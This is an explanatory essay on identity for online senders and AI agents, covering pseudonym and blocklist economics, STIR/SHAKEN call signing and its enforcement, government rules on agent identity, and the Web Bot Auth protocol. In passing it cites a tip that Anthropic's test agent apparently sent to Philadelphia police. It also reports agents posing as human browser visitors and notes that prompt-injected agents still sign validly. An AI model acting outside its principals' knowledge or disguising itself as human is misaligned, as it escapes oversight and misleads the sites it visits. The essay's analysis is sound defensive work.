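A blocklist works only if the offender cannot easily come back under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse this problem with a game. In each round, chance pairs up the players, and both members of a pair decide at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Everybody can see what each name has done before. The payoffs are:

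| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

If nobody can change names, good behaviour is easy to sustain. The other players cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round, so a cheat gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take a new one and look like an honest newcomer. The players then have to deter cheating by treating newcomers badly. Under what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return. Taking a new name then loses a player as many points as cheating gains, so established players behave well towards each other.

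Honest newcomers pay for this. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. If a share α of the players leaves each round and as many new ones arrive, the best average payoff that the group can sustain is:

1 − α/(2 − α)

The average payoff is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round and about 0.86 when a quarter leave, compared with 1 for full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes. Trusting newcomers until something goes wrong does not help, because in a large group something goes wrong nearly every round.

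The average loss is modest partly because players who stay can later collect dues from others. Someone who visits only once pays dues without ever collecting any. Many agents would do the same if each instance had its own name, since an instance may exist for a single task. An operator can avoid this by putting all its instances under one lasting name, but then one instance's bad behaviour harms the reputation of the rest.

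Charging for names is the obvious alternative, but Friedman and Resnick show that it can fail when some players are much richer than others. Suppose that a point in the game is worth 100 times as much money to rich players as to poor ones, and that players stay for ten rounds on average. To deter a rich player from cheating for one extra point, the fee must exceed what a point is worth to that player. To a poor player, the same fee is worth more than 100 points, while a lifetime of cooperation earns about 10, so the poor player stays away.

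"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors a name that each person can get only once for a given community, issued by an intermediary that checks who is asking but cannot see which name the person receives. Members then have no need to distrust newcomers who use such names. But the intermediary must be the only one serving that community, or at least share records with its competitors, because otherwise people could get a name from each.

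### What a ban has to cost

For someone who attacks for money, a ban deters only if:

cost of a new identity > profit per hour × expected hours until the next listing

This example assumes that a new domain costs about $10 and that a blocklist takes 21 hours to list it, the length of the average phishing campaign. An attacker who sends junk earns 20 cents an hour, or $4.20 before the domain is listed. Another who runs a phishing site earns $50 an hour, or $1,050. The table also includes the $177 that Ian Carroll spent on his "Stripe, Inc" company and its certificate, and a hypothetical scheme in which a verified company pays a $5,000 deposit and loses it if banned.

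| Identity | Cost | Result for the junk sender | Result for the phisher | Reaction time at which the phisher breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | $10 | Loses $5.80 | Gains $1,040 | 12 minutes |
| Newly registered company | $177 | Loses $172.80 | Gains $873 | About 3½ hours |
| Company with a deposit | $5,000 | Loses $4,995.80 | Loses $3,950 | 100 hours |

Banning a domain stops the junk sender but barely affects the phisher. Verifying a company's name does not stop the phisher either, unless it also exposes a real person to prosecution. The deposit works, but few hobbyists could afford it. These figures hold only if the ban applies to the identity that was expensive to get. If a list blocks only the company's domain, the deposit is no deterrent because the company can buy another domain for ten dollars.

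List keepers can also make it harder to switch identities by making new names useless for a while. Spamhaus puts newly registered domains, and dormant ones that become active, on a special list for 24 hours. In *Newly registered domains* (2016), Branagh justifies this for Spamhaus because legitimate organisations rarely use a domain immediately, though Spamhaus concedes that a new domain is not bad in itself. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2025) counts 43.5 million new domains in six months, or nearly 240,000 a day, so the list could hold that many names at any moment, most of which have done nothing. A day's delay matters little to a hotel that is planning a website, but it matters more to someone who registers a domain to collect donations after a flood.

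### Agents that can make their own names

The cost of a new identity includes labour as well as the registration fee. Somebody has to choose a name, set up its DNS records, open accounts and perhaps behave well for a few weeks to build a record. If this takes half an hour of a person's time, worth $10, then a $10 domain costs $20 in total, and an attack that earns $15 before the domain is blocklisted loses money. If an agent does the same work for a few cents, the attack is profitable. Free accounts are affected even more, because nearly all of their cost was labour.

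Agents also make waiting periods much less effective. A person can look after only a few names while they age, but an agent can maintain hundreds, send harmless messages from each, and have another ready whenever one is blocked. List keepers can use AI to react faster too, which gives an attacker less time to use each name, but they would have to catch the phisher in the table within twelve minutes every time. Automation does not reduce a fee the attacker must pay or a deposit they must forfeit.

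A shared blocklist for agents would also need a suitable identifier to list. Network addresses are a poor choice because many people can share one. Hsu and colleagues found that 14% of massively shared traffic came from cloud providers, largely through proxy services that relay many people's requests. Cryptographic keys and domains are too easy to replace. A list of verified operators would be harder to escape, but someone would have to verify them, and people who run an agent at home might have no company to register.

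Sites may therefore come to rely more on allow lists, which name the parties to let in. These already exist for email and use the same DNS lookup as blocklists. Taking a new name doesn't get anyone past an allow list, since a new identity starts with no standing. But an allow list gives its keeper more power than a blocklist does. The keeper can exclude a newcomer by ignoring its application, whereas Spamhaus has to make a decision, and usually give a reason, before it can shut a sender out.

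## Attestation required by law: signed caller ID and the first rules for agents

Telephone companies in the United States already use an allow list, the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, set up in 2021. They may accept calls only from companies with a filing in it. They must also sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, so that the receiving company can check where a call came from. Signing is a legal duty, unlike the rules that Google and Yahoo could impose on email senders because they own the mailboxes.

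The law requires signed caller ID because caller ID is easy to forge. The caller's equipment can supply the number that appears on the screen, which lets a business show its main number when an employee calls from another line. Criminals do the same to make their calls appear to come from a bank, for example, which is called spoofing. They often spoof numbers in robocalls, which are dialed by a machine and use a recorded or synthetic voice.

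### One call, three levels

Suppose the hotel's receptionist calls a guest to confirm a booking. The hotel's telephone company, known as the originating provider, signs the details of the call together with a letter grade:

*s* = Sign(provider's private key, calling number, called number, time, level)

The call carries the signature and the address of the provider's certificate. The guest's telephone company fetches the certificate, checks the signature, and can feed the result into software that blocks calls or labels them as likely spam. Because the signature covers the called number and the time, a criminal can't reuse it to call many other numbers, as spammers reuse DKIM signatures on bulk email.

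| Level | What the signing company claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's right to the number | The hotel calls from a number that this company assigned to it |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to the number | The hotel shows a number that it got from another company |
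| C | It has no relationship with the caller and only passes the call on | The call arrived from a foreign network |

The hotel's telephone company signs the call, and it vouches only for the hotel's right to use the number. A swindler who rents a number and calls from it also gets an A-level attestation.

Even a careful phone company may lack the information it needs to grade a call. Many businesses get their numbers from one company and place their calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number. Others buy service from a reseller, who may have bought it from another reseller, so the company that signs the call does not know who is making it.

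### Who may sign, and who can stop them

Unlike an email sender, who can publish a key without asking anyone, a telephone company needs a token from the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the industry runs and funds, before it can get a certificate. STI-GA's administrator, iconectiv, checks that the applicant has a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The company can then get its certificate from any of 11 approved certification authorities. Certificates expire, and the company must show its token again to renew. According to STI-GA (2026), the annual fee ranges from $450 for the smallest companies to $97,500 for the largest.

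The certification authorities issue the certificates, but two other bodies can expel a company. STI-GA can revoke a company's token, after which the company can no longer sign calls. The FCC can remove a company from the database, and every other company then has two days to start blocking all its calls. A company that loses its token can appeal to the FCC, though none had done so by May 2026. An issuer of web certificates that loses Chrome's trust has no outside body to appeal to.

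### Half of calls, five years after the deadline

The industry founded STI-GA in 2018. The next year, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to make telephone companies deploy STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021 (FCC, 2026). Some companies got extensions. Others let a supplier sign their calls with the supplier's certificate, so the signature named the wrong company. The FCC (2025) required each company to sign with its own certificate by 18 September 2025. STI-GA authorised more than 550 new companies in 2025, up from just over 100 the year before, bringing the total to more than 1,900.

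TransNexus, which sells STIR/SHAKEN software, publishes monthly figures on the calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other companies. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that 38.0% of calls arrived signed, the lowest share in 18 months. The new rule took effect that month, and some companies may have lost their supplier's signature before getting their own certificate. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has recorded.

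Older equipment accounts for much of the gap. STIR/SHAKEN puts the signature in the message that sets up a call over the Internet Protocol (IP), and older switches have no place for it. A single old link anywhere along the route is enough to lose it. Suppose that 90% of calls start out signed, that each call crosses three links between companies, and that 85% of links use IP. The share that arrives signed is then:

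0.90 × 0.85³ ≈ 55%

These inputs are invented, but they show how only about half of a network's calls can arrive signed even when most of its companies comply.

Small companies lag furthest behind. In *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*, Smalley cites figures from Transaction Network Services (TNS), an industry supplier, showing that larger companies use the signatures 85% of the time and smaller ones 20%. TNS attributes the gap to the cost of moving to IP. An old, non-IP link also helps a dishonest company keep its name off a call.

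The industry has written three standards for authenticating calls on older networks. One of them carries the signature across those networks, but only if each pair of companies agrees to use it, according to Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a ban on accepting unsigned calls that arrive over IP.

### What an A is worth

TransNexus also counts the robocalls among the calls at each level. Multiplying its figures for August 2026 gives the last column:

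| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them | Robocalls per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

About 55% of the robocalls in the table (76 of 138) carried an A or a B. The table leaves out unsigned calls and the 7% of calls that TransNexus counts as signed without giving their level.

The grades carry some information, since a call with a C is nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. By Edelman's test for trust seals, an A should raise a receiving company's confidence a little. But the average includes a small group of signers whose grades are useless. TransNexus ranked companies by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls, and the worst ten gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

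The results look worse in studies of calls known to be illegal. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, cites several. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, put the share of illegal calls with an A at 48%. An A on a spoofed call is always false, but a B may not be, because a signer who gives a B makes no claim about the number.

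The clearest evidence of false grades comes from TNS, which looked at calls showing invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain top-tier companies gave an A to about 8% of these calls. Companies outside the top tier gave one to 57%, which is too high for occasional error to explain.

The FCC blames vague criteria as well as dishonest companies. Money probably matters at least as much. Numeracle told the FCC that originating companies earn more when they carry more calls, whether or not the calls are legitimate. TRUSTe had a similar reason to keep its paying members, but it also had its own seal's reputation to protect, while a small telephone company that gives out false A's damages a grade shared by the whole industry.

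### The Lingo case

In January 2024, before the presidential primary, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Joe Biden. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had directed the calls. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of them with an A-level attestation, the highest level. Lingo's customer had certified that it had a right to use the numbers, and Lingo accepted this without verifying it.

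In May, the FCC (2024) proposed fining Lingo $2 million, its first fine for breaking the caller ID rules in this way. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and a compliance plan that requires it to know its customers, according to Telecompetitor (2024). The settlement comes to about $251 a call, which would ruin most robocall businesses if the FCC imposed it regularly. But the calls had drawn national attention, and two years later the FCC still described the case as its most prominent action against improper grades.

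The signatures on the Biden calls were cryptographically valid and correctly identified Lingo, but they were not reliable evidence about the caller, because Lingo had not checked what it signed. If an agent company attested its users' identities based only on a ticked box, its proofs would be just as unreliable as evidence of who those users were.

### Tracing calls

STIR/SHAKEN has been more useful for finding out which company let a call onto the phone network. Without a signature, investigators have to ask the recipient's telephone company who handed it the call, then ask that company the same question, and so on back to the source. A signature can identify the originating company immediately. STI-GA reports that this makes tracing faster, which is plausible, but it gives no figure.

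The Industry Traceback Group, which traces calls, presented its 2025 findings to the FCC. According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, the originating company had signed the call itself in 65% of traces. In these cases the signature identified the right company, even where the attestation grade was wrong.

The rest of the findings show how signatures can be unreliable. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the call's path had signed with an A or a B. Some signers were not in the call's path, and a few companies signed with revoked certificates. About 45 traces led to a hacked calling platform that sent out spoofed calls signed with an A. The group traces only suspicious calls, so these numbers don't describe ordinary traffic.

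The group also found that under 10% of its traces ended abroad in 2025, compared with about half in 2020. However, companies declare their own country of origin, so at least part of the foreign traffic may now come through companies that have filed as American. On average, at least 30 new companies appeared in the traces each month. Most had filings that placed them in the United States, and some filings used the stolen identity of another company.

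### Expulsion, mostly for paperwork

*FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025. The FCC removed nearly all of them in August 2025, first 185 and then over 1,200 more, for failing to keep their filings accurate (FCC, 2025). It removed another 14 in September 2026 for deficient filings (FCC, 2026). On 13 November, it removed the eight providers in Keith's headline for ignoring repeated requests for information about suspicious calls. Companies must answer these requests within 24 hours.

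None of these announcements gives false signing as the reason. It is much easier to prove that a company's filing is faulty than that the company gave a call the wrong grade, and a company that neglects one rule may well neglect the others. But enforcement based on filings can miss a careful criminal who keeps the paperwork in order.

Removal from the database also doesn't automatically end a company's right to sign. After an FCC order in December 2024 covering more than 2,000 filings, STI-GA and its administrator checked those companies against their token holders and found 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025 they had revoked seven tokens. Some companies had quickly filed again, and others had a second filing under the name of an owner or affiliate. STI-GA says it moved slowly to avoid revoking a token by mistake, which is a reasonable concern because a mistake stops an honest company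 from signing.

In 2025 STI-GA's administrator revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and 99 for failure to supply the revenue data used to calculate fees, and later restored 60 of them. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. It took up complaints about false grades with some companies, which corrected the problem and kept their tokens or got them back. The FCC suspects that STI-GA relies on an overly formal complaints process and "may be too forgiving".

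The FCC proposes making STI-GA a stronger "gatekeeper". It would have to vet each applicant, collect evidence from the Industry Traceback Group and others without waiting for formal complaints, and permanently remove violators. The FCC asks whether ten business days is a reasonable time to review evidence and act. Companies that STI-GA rejected could appeal to the FCC, as companies that lose a token already can.

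The proposed vetting would also make a new corporate identity harder to obtain. Applicants would have to give a real place of business rather than a virtual office or a mailbox, copies of identity documents for their owners and leaders, and the name of anyone who owns 10% or more. They would also have to disclose recent investigations into other companies those people had run. Telephone companies would have to demand the same information from any company whose calls they accept, and keep it for at least four years.

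There is a good case for this, because the number of serious offenders seems to be small. In a sample analysed by ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, 25 companies accounted for 80% of illegal calls and 45 for 90%. Expelling a few dozen companies would do a lot of good if they stayed out. However, some would return using stolen identities, and honest small companies would have to submit their owners' documents repeatedly.

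These were still proposals in May 2026. The FCC has since adopted narrower rules, under which internet telephone companies need new certifications before they get direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

### What governments ask of agents

STIR/SHAKEN already covers an agent's phone call to a restaurant, because the telephone company must sign the call regardless of who or what is speaking. No comparable rule covers an agent that fills in the restaurant's web form. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore in April 2026. It found no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and none of the main measures elsewhere requires an agent to prove to a website who runs it.

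| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Must an agent prove its identity to a receiving party? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | No |
| US concept paper on agent identity | No | No |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Yes, companies that supply or use certain AI systems | No, but people must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| EU identity wallets | Yes, member states must offer them and some services must accept them | No, a wallet identifies a person or an organisation |
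| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | No |

Both American efforts come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published the concept paper the same year. The paper sets out five areas of work on agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it contains no guidance on implementation. This work could matter a great deal later, because laws and government contracts often make NIST's publications binding.

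Article 50 is the most important of the binding rules. Suppliers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Suppliers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Otsuka and colleagues say the article applies from August 2026. When they wrote, EU lawmakers were still negotiating changes to the Act's timetable, including extra time for existing systems to start marking generated content.

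If Article 50 had applied to the Philadelphia tip, it might have required a line saying that an AI had written the message. But the article doesn't require proof, so the recipient would have no signature to check. An agent's operator could leave the line out, and a person could add it as a prank. The police also would not have learned from the line that they should call Anthropic. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, likewise cover AI-generated content and not the identity of whoever runs the agent.

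The EU's identity wallets come closer to real proof. The revised electronic identity regulation, eIDAS 2.0, requires each member state to offer an app for storing official credentials and presenting them online. Using the app is voluntary, but banks, very large platforms and some other services will have to accept it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the designers had citizens in mind, not agents. A wallet could establish who a user is, and the user might then sign a statement authorising an agent, but the regulation doesn't require websites to ask for such a statement.

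Singapore's media and technology regulator published its *Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. An earlier addendum from the country's Cyber Security Agency lists identity spoofing among the threats to agents and suggests authentication controls. Both cover how an organisation should manage its own agents, and neither gives website operators in Singapore a new right to know whose agent is visiting.

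A law for agents modelled on STIR/SHAKEN would need a group to regulate. The FCC was able to put the duty on telephone companies, 10,872 of which had filings in its database in April 2026, rather than on the holders of 471 million telephone connections. It defends its plan for stricter vetting partly by arguing that there are far fewer companies than customers. For agents, the closest equivalents are the companies that host models and run agents for others. Rules for these companies would not cover anyone who runs an open model on a home computer.

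Many organisations could not comply yet anyway. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If several agents share a key, even their operator may not know which one sent a request. For now, the pressure to fix this comes mainly from private companies, such as the card networks that set terms for purchases by agents.

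## Signed requests: Web Bot Auth

Some operators now use a protocol called Web Bot Auth to tell websites who runs their agents, although no law requires this. The agent signs each request and names a web address where its operator publishes the matching public key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. As with DKIM signatures on email, anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking permission.

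The protocol began at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Meunier (2025), an engineer there, announced the first drafts on an IETF mailing list in May 2025. He wrote the current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, with Major, who works at Google (Meunier and Major, 2026). The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted it on 1 September 2026, but it is still a draft, so details may change.

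Until now, sites have recognised bots mainly by network address, which can change or be shared, and by the User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the software but that anyone can copy. An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site it visits, but this is practical only for a few partners, not the whole web.

### One request, header by header

Suppose a traveller asks an agent run by a company called Roomfinder to look at the hotel's rooms. The agent sends this request, with the long codes shortened:

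```
GET /rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: harbourhotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://roomfinder.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Tm90YVJl...:
```

The first two lines appear in any web request and tell the hotel's server which page the visitor wants. The protocol adds three headers:

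| Header | What it contains | What the hotel's server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where Roomfinder publishes its keys | Fetches the keys, unless it has a recent copy |
| Signature-Input | The parts of the request that the agent signed, the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, a hash of the public key, and a tag naming the protocol | Picks the right key, refuses expired signatures and reassembles the signed text |
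| Signature | The signature itself | Checks it against the key and the signed text |

In the notation used for other signatures:

*s* = Sign(Roomfinder's private key, site, method, path, key address, times, key hash, tag)

"Method" is the kind of request, such as GET for reading a page or POST for submitting a form. To find the keys, the server adds a fixed path to the address in the Signature-Agent header:

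`https://roomfinder.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`

The file there lists Roomfinder's current public keys. The server fetches it over HTTPS, so an attacker with a fraudulent web certificate could supply false keys. The server's software may lack the protections that browsers had in the eMudhra case. A stranger also chose the address, so it might lead to an enormous file or to a machine on the hotel's internal network. Meunier and Major recommend guarding against both.

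The server must store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise a criminal could publish a key at his own domain and visit the hotel's site once, so that its server stores the key. He could then send a request that names roomfinder.example but carries his own signature. If the server looked up only the key, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to Roomfinder. Roomfinder couldn't notice or stop this, because the server would never have fetched Roomfinder's own file.

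### Copied requests

The two times in the example are noon UTC on 5 December 2026 and one minute later. Anyone who copies the request can resend it to the hotel within that minute, and the signature will still be valid. HTTPS hides requests from ordinary eavesdroppers, but a leaked log or a careless intermediary could expose one. The signature covers the hotel's domain, so nobody can reuse it at another site.

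Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last at most 24 hours. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators last updated in August 2026, suggests that a minute is often enough. An agent can also include a nonce, a random value used only once, so that the site can refuse a repeated request. This works only if all the site's servers share a record of the nonces they have seen. Cloudflare recommends nonces but does not check them.

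The parts of a request that the agent signs determine how a thief could use a copied signature. The protocol requires the agent to sign only the site's domain (or the full address of the page) and the address of its keys. If the agent in the example had signed only the domain and the address of its keys, a thief could have used the signature on any other request to the hotel until it expired.

Even the fuller signature in the example would not cover the body of a request, which usually carries the contents of a form. To protect them, the agent must add a hash of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. That is sensible for search crawlers but a poor choice for agents that fill in forms. If Anthropic's test agent had signed only the minimum in its request to the Philadelphia police, the signature would not have covered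 the words of the tip, and Anthropic could have denied that its agent wrote them.

### New keys and stolen keys

To replace a key, Roomfinder only has to add the new one to its file, start signing with it, and later delete the old one. Sites recognise Roomfinder by the file's address, which stays the same, so Roomfinder keeps its reputation.

Deleting a stolen key works much less well. Suppose a thief copies Roomfinder's private key, and Roomfinder notices and deletes the public key from its file at 11:00. The hotel's server last fetched the file at 10:55, and Roomfinder had told servers they could keep it for 24 hours. The hotel will accept the thief's requests until 10:55 the next morning. Roomfinder has no way to warn the hotel and doesn't know which sites hold a copy. Meunier and Major state that the protocol has no mechanism for revoking keys.

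They call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. This is true for a copied signature but not for a stolen key, because the thief can use the key to sign new requests. An operator could tell sites to fetch its file every few minutes, but this would increase traffic, and the operator would lose its verified status whenever the file was unreachable. Browser makers solved a similar problem with web certificates by collecting revocations and sending them to users, but nobody does this for agents' keys.

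### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it proves nothing else. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The hotel therefore knows that the request came from whoever controls roomfinder.example, but not whether Roomfinder is a real company or whether the traveller exists. An agent compromised by prompt injection still produces valid signatures.

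An operator can also abandon its address and start again at another, and nothing in the protocol prevents this. It doesn't need to buy a new domain, because a domain's owner can create any number of subdomains for free, and the protocol treats each as a separate identity. The protocol also allows operators to publish keys at several addresses within one domain. A block therefore has little effect unless it covers the whole domain. Google takes a similar approach to email, adding up the mail from all of a sender's subdomains.

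Meunier and Major designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". It helps them as DKIM helps honest email senders, because a site can keep a record of an agent's conduct that an impostor can't damage without stealing a key.

A record is less useful when many people share it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests as ChatGPT agent, whoever is using it. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, began by signing every customer's requests with one key. A site that blocks that key because of one abusive customer also blocks the others, just as blocking a shared network address can block everyone behind it. Amazon plans to give each customer a separate key.

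A request can carry several signatures, which helps when more than one system handles it. Meunier and Major give the example of a personal agent that uses a browser running on another company's servers. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

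The draft advises against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could use it to track that person. But when someone runs a single agent from a personal domain, the key points to them anyway, because nobody else shares the domain. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different system, in which a site can tell wanted bots from unwanted ones and limit their requests without learning which sender made any given request.

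### Why a missing signature proves nothing

Most web requests are unsigned because they come from browsers and bots that have never used the protocol. Meunier and Major conclude that a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person, an honest bot or a bot in disguise, and that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. They also want sites to distinguish an invalid signature from one they could not check, for instance because the operator's key file was offline.

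Web Bot Auth lets an honest agent prove its origin but does much less to stop others from using its name. In email, the owner of a domain can use DMARC to ask receivers to refuse unauthenticated mail that uses the domain's name. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent, so Roomfinder cannot use it to tell sites that it signs everything. A scraper can copy Roomfinder's User-Agent, leave out the signature, and be no easier to catch than before Roomfinder began signing.

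This could change if most honest agents signed their requests. A site could then reasonably suspect an agent that did not, provided it could tell that the visitor was an agent, which is a separate and harder problem.

### What the working group left out

The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, approved in October 2025, limits the group to proving which company or product a bot belongs to, and to passing on further information about the operator. It rules out several things that sites would also like to know:

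| Excluded from the group's work | What a site must find out in some other way |
|---|---|
| Tracking or assigning reputation | Whether the agent has behaved well elsewhere |
| A vocabulary for bots' intents | What the agent means to do with the page |
| Authenticating end users | Whom the agent acts for |
| Detecting bots that do not take part | Whether an unsigned visitor is an agent |

The charter also covers only websites meant for people. It excludes APIs and the channels agents use to communicate with each other, where they may do a growing share of their work.

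Most of these limits are sensible. Engineers can agree on how to format a signature far more easily than on what counts as abuse, and a standards body that rated bots would become a gatekeeper. But sites need more than signatures, so private companies will supply what the charter leaves out. Cloudflare already rates bots and asks operators to declare what their bots do. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) also introduces a joint effort on the missing link between agents and users.

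The group is behind schedule, even though its task is narrow. It was supposed to submit the signature protocol for final approval in April 2026 and guidance on operating it in August, but it only adopted its first draft in September. By then, companies had been using the protocol for more than a year.

### Who signs, and who checks

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, traces the spread of the protocol. The main steps were:

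| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare | Accepts signatures as proof of identity in its Verified Bots programme |
| 28 August 2025 | Cloudflare | Creates a separate class, "signed agents", for agents that users direct |
| 30 October 2025 | Amazon and Cloudflare | Propose a format for lists of agents; AgentCore's browser already signs with a shared key |
| 4 May 2026 | Google | Publishes instructions for checking signatures from Google-Agent, which signs some of its requests as an experiment |
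| 1 July 2026 | Cloudflare | Merges signed agents into the Verified programme |

In *The age of agents*, Lee announced the first signed agents from outside Cloudflare: ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Visa and Mastercard have used the same protocol to build systems for purchases by agents. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, also checks signatures on requests to its customers' sites and keeps its own directory of bots.

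Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement. It signs only some requests, so a site that refused every unsigned request from Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones.

Nobody appears to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. The nearest figure comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents. It found that only ChatGPT agent signed its requests, while six agents used browser-like names and home or local addresses that made them resemble human visitors. The survey counted products rather than requests, and it predates Google's experiment. Meanwhile, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to the security company HUMAN Security, cited in Fortune (2026).

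Cloudflare's guide also shows how a large company's version of a standard can matter more than the standard. Early drafts put a plain address in the Signature-Agent header, but the September draft requires a label in front of it, as in the example above. According to the August guide, Cloudflare rejects the labelled form. Unless Cloudflare has since changed its software, an operator that follows the IETF draft exactly will fail Cloudflare's check. Operators that want to reach the fifth of the web behind Cloudflare will presumably use the form it accepts.

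### Admission to Cloudflare's list

Meunier and Major want the protocol to work between parties that have never dealt with each other. Any site can fetch Roomfinder's key and check its signature without prior arrangement. Cloudflare, however, treats a bot as verified only after the operator registers its key file and Cloudflare approves it. Cloudflare's test page returns an error for a well-formed signature if the operator has not registered the key.

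Cloudflare's *Verified bots* lists two requirements. A bot must identify itself honestly, either by signing its requests or by the older method of publishing its IP addresses. It must also not behave abusively, which means keeping to a reasonable request rate and obeying robots.txt, the file a site uses to tell bots which pages to avoid. Cloudflare may remove a bot if its traffic does not match its declared purpose or if the service has unpatched security holes.

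Cloudflare used this power in August 2025, when it removed the AI search company Perplexity after accusing it of disguising its crawlers. It said Perplexity's behaviour was incompatible with what site owners wanted. Cloudflare can therefore expel a bot for its conduct, even if no key was stolen and no signature was false. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced regular checks on whether listed bots obey robots.txt and sites' requests to slow down. TRUSTe promised to recheck its members and often failed to. Cloudflare is better placed to keep such a promise because it already sees the traffic, though only traffic that reaches its own customers.

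Being on the list no longer guarantees access. The Decoder reports that Cloudflare once let all verified bots through automatically, but that since July 2026 access has depended on a bot's category. Unverified bots are still blocked by default, according to PPC Land. For domains that joined from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a default setting that blocks agents from pages with advertisements. If the hotel launched a new site with advertisements on some pages, Roomfinder's verified agent could not read those pages until the hotel changed the setting.

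Site owners can overrule Cloudflare, but many probably won't. PPC Land cites Cloudflare's finding that AI bots visited 39% of its million most popular sites in June 2024 and that only 2.98% of those sites blocked or challenged them. Cloudflare had not yet made blocking the default, and some owners may have welcomed the visits. The low figure is still some evidence that most owners leave such settings alone, which gives considerable power to whoever chooses the defaults.

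### The dispute over gatekeeping

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are useful but objects to how companies have used them. It argues that new and unusual agents start at a disadvantage if one network's list becomes the generally accepted mark of a good agent. It also criticizes Cloudflare for supporting only part of the signature standard, which makes it harder for different companies' systems to work together.

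Crawlbase claims that Cloudflare's purpose in accepting signatures was always to block AI crawlers and let sites charge them, and that the web is splitting into separate lanes for signed and unsigned traffic. Cloudflare began accepting signatures on 1 July 2025, the same day it started blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial in which sites could charge them for access. Crawlbase sells web crawling, so it loses money when sites block bots. But its dates are right, and a site does need to identify a crawler before charging it.

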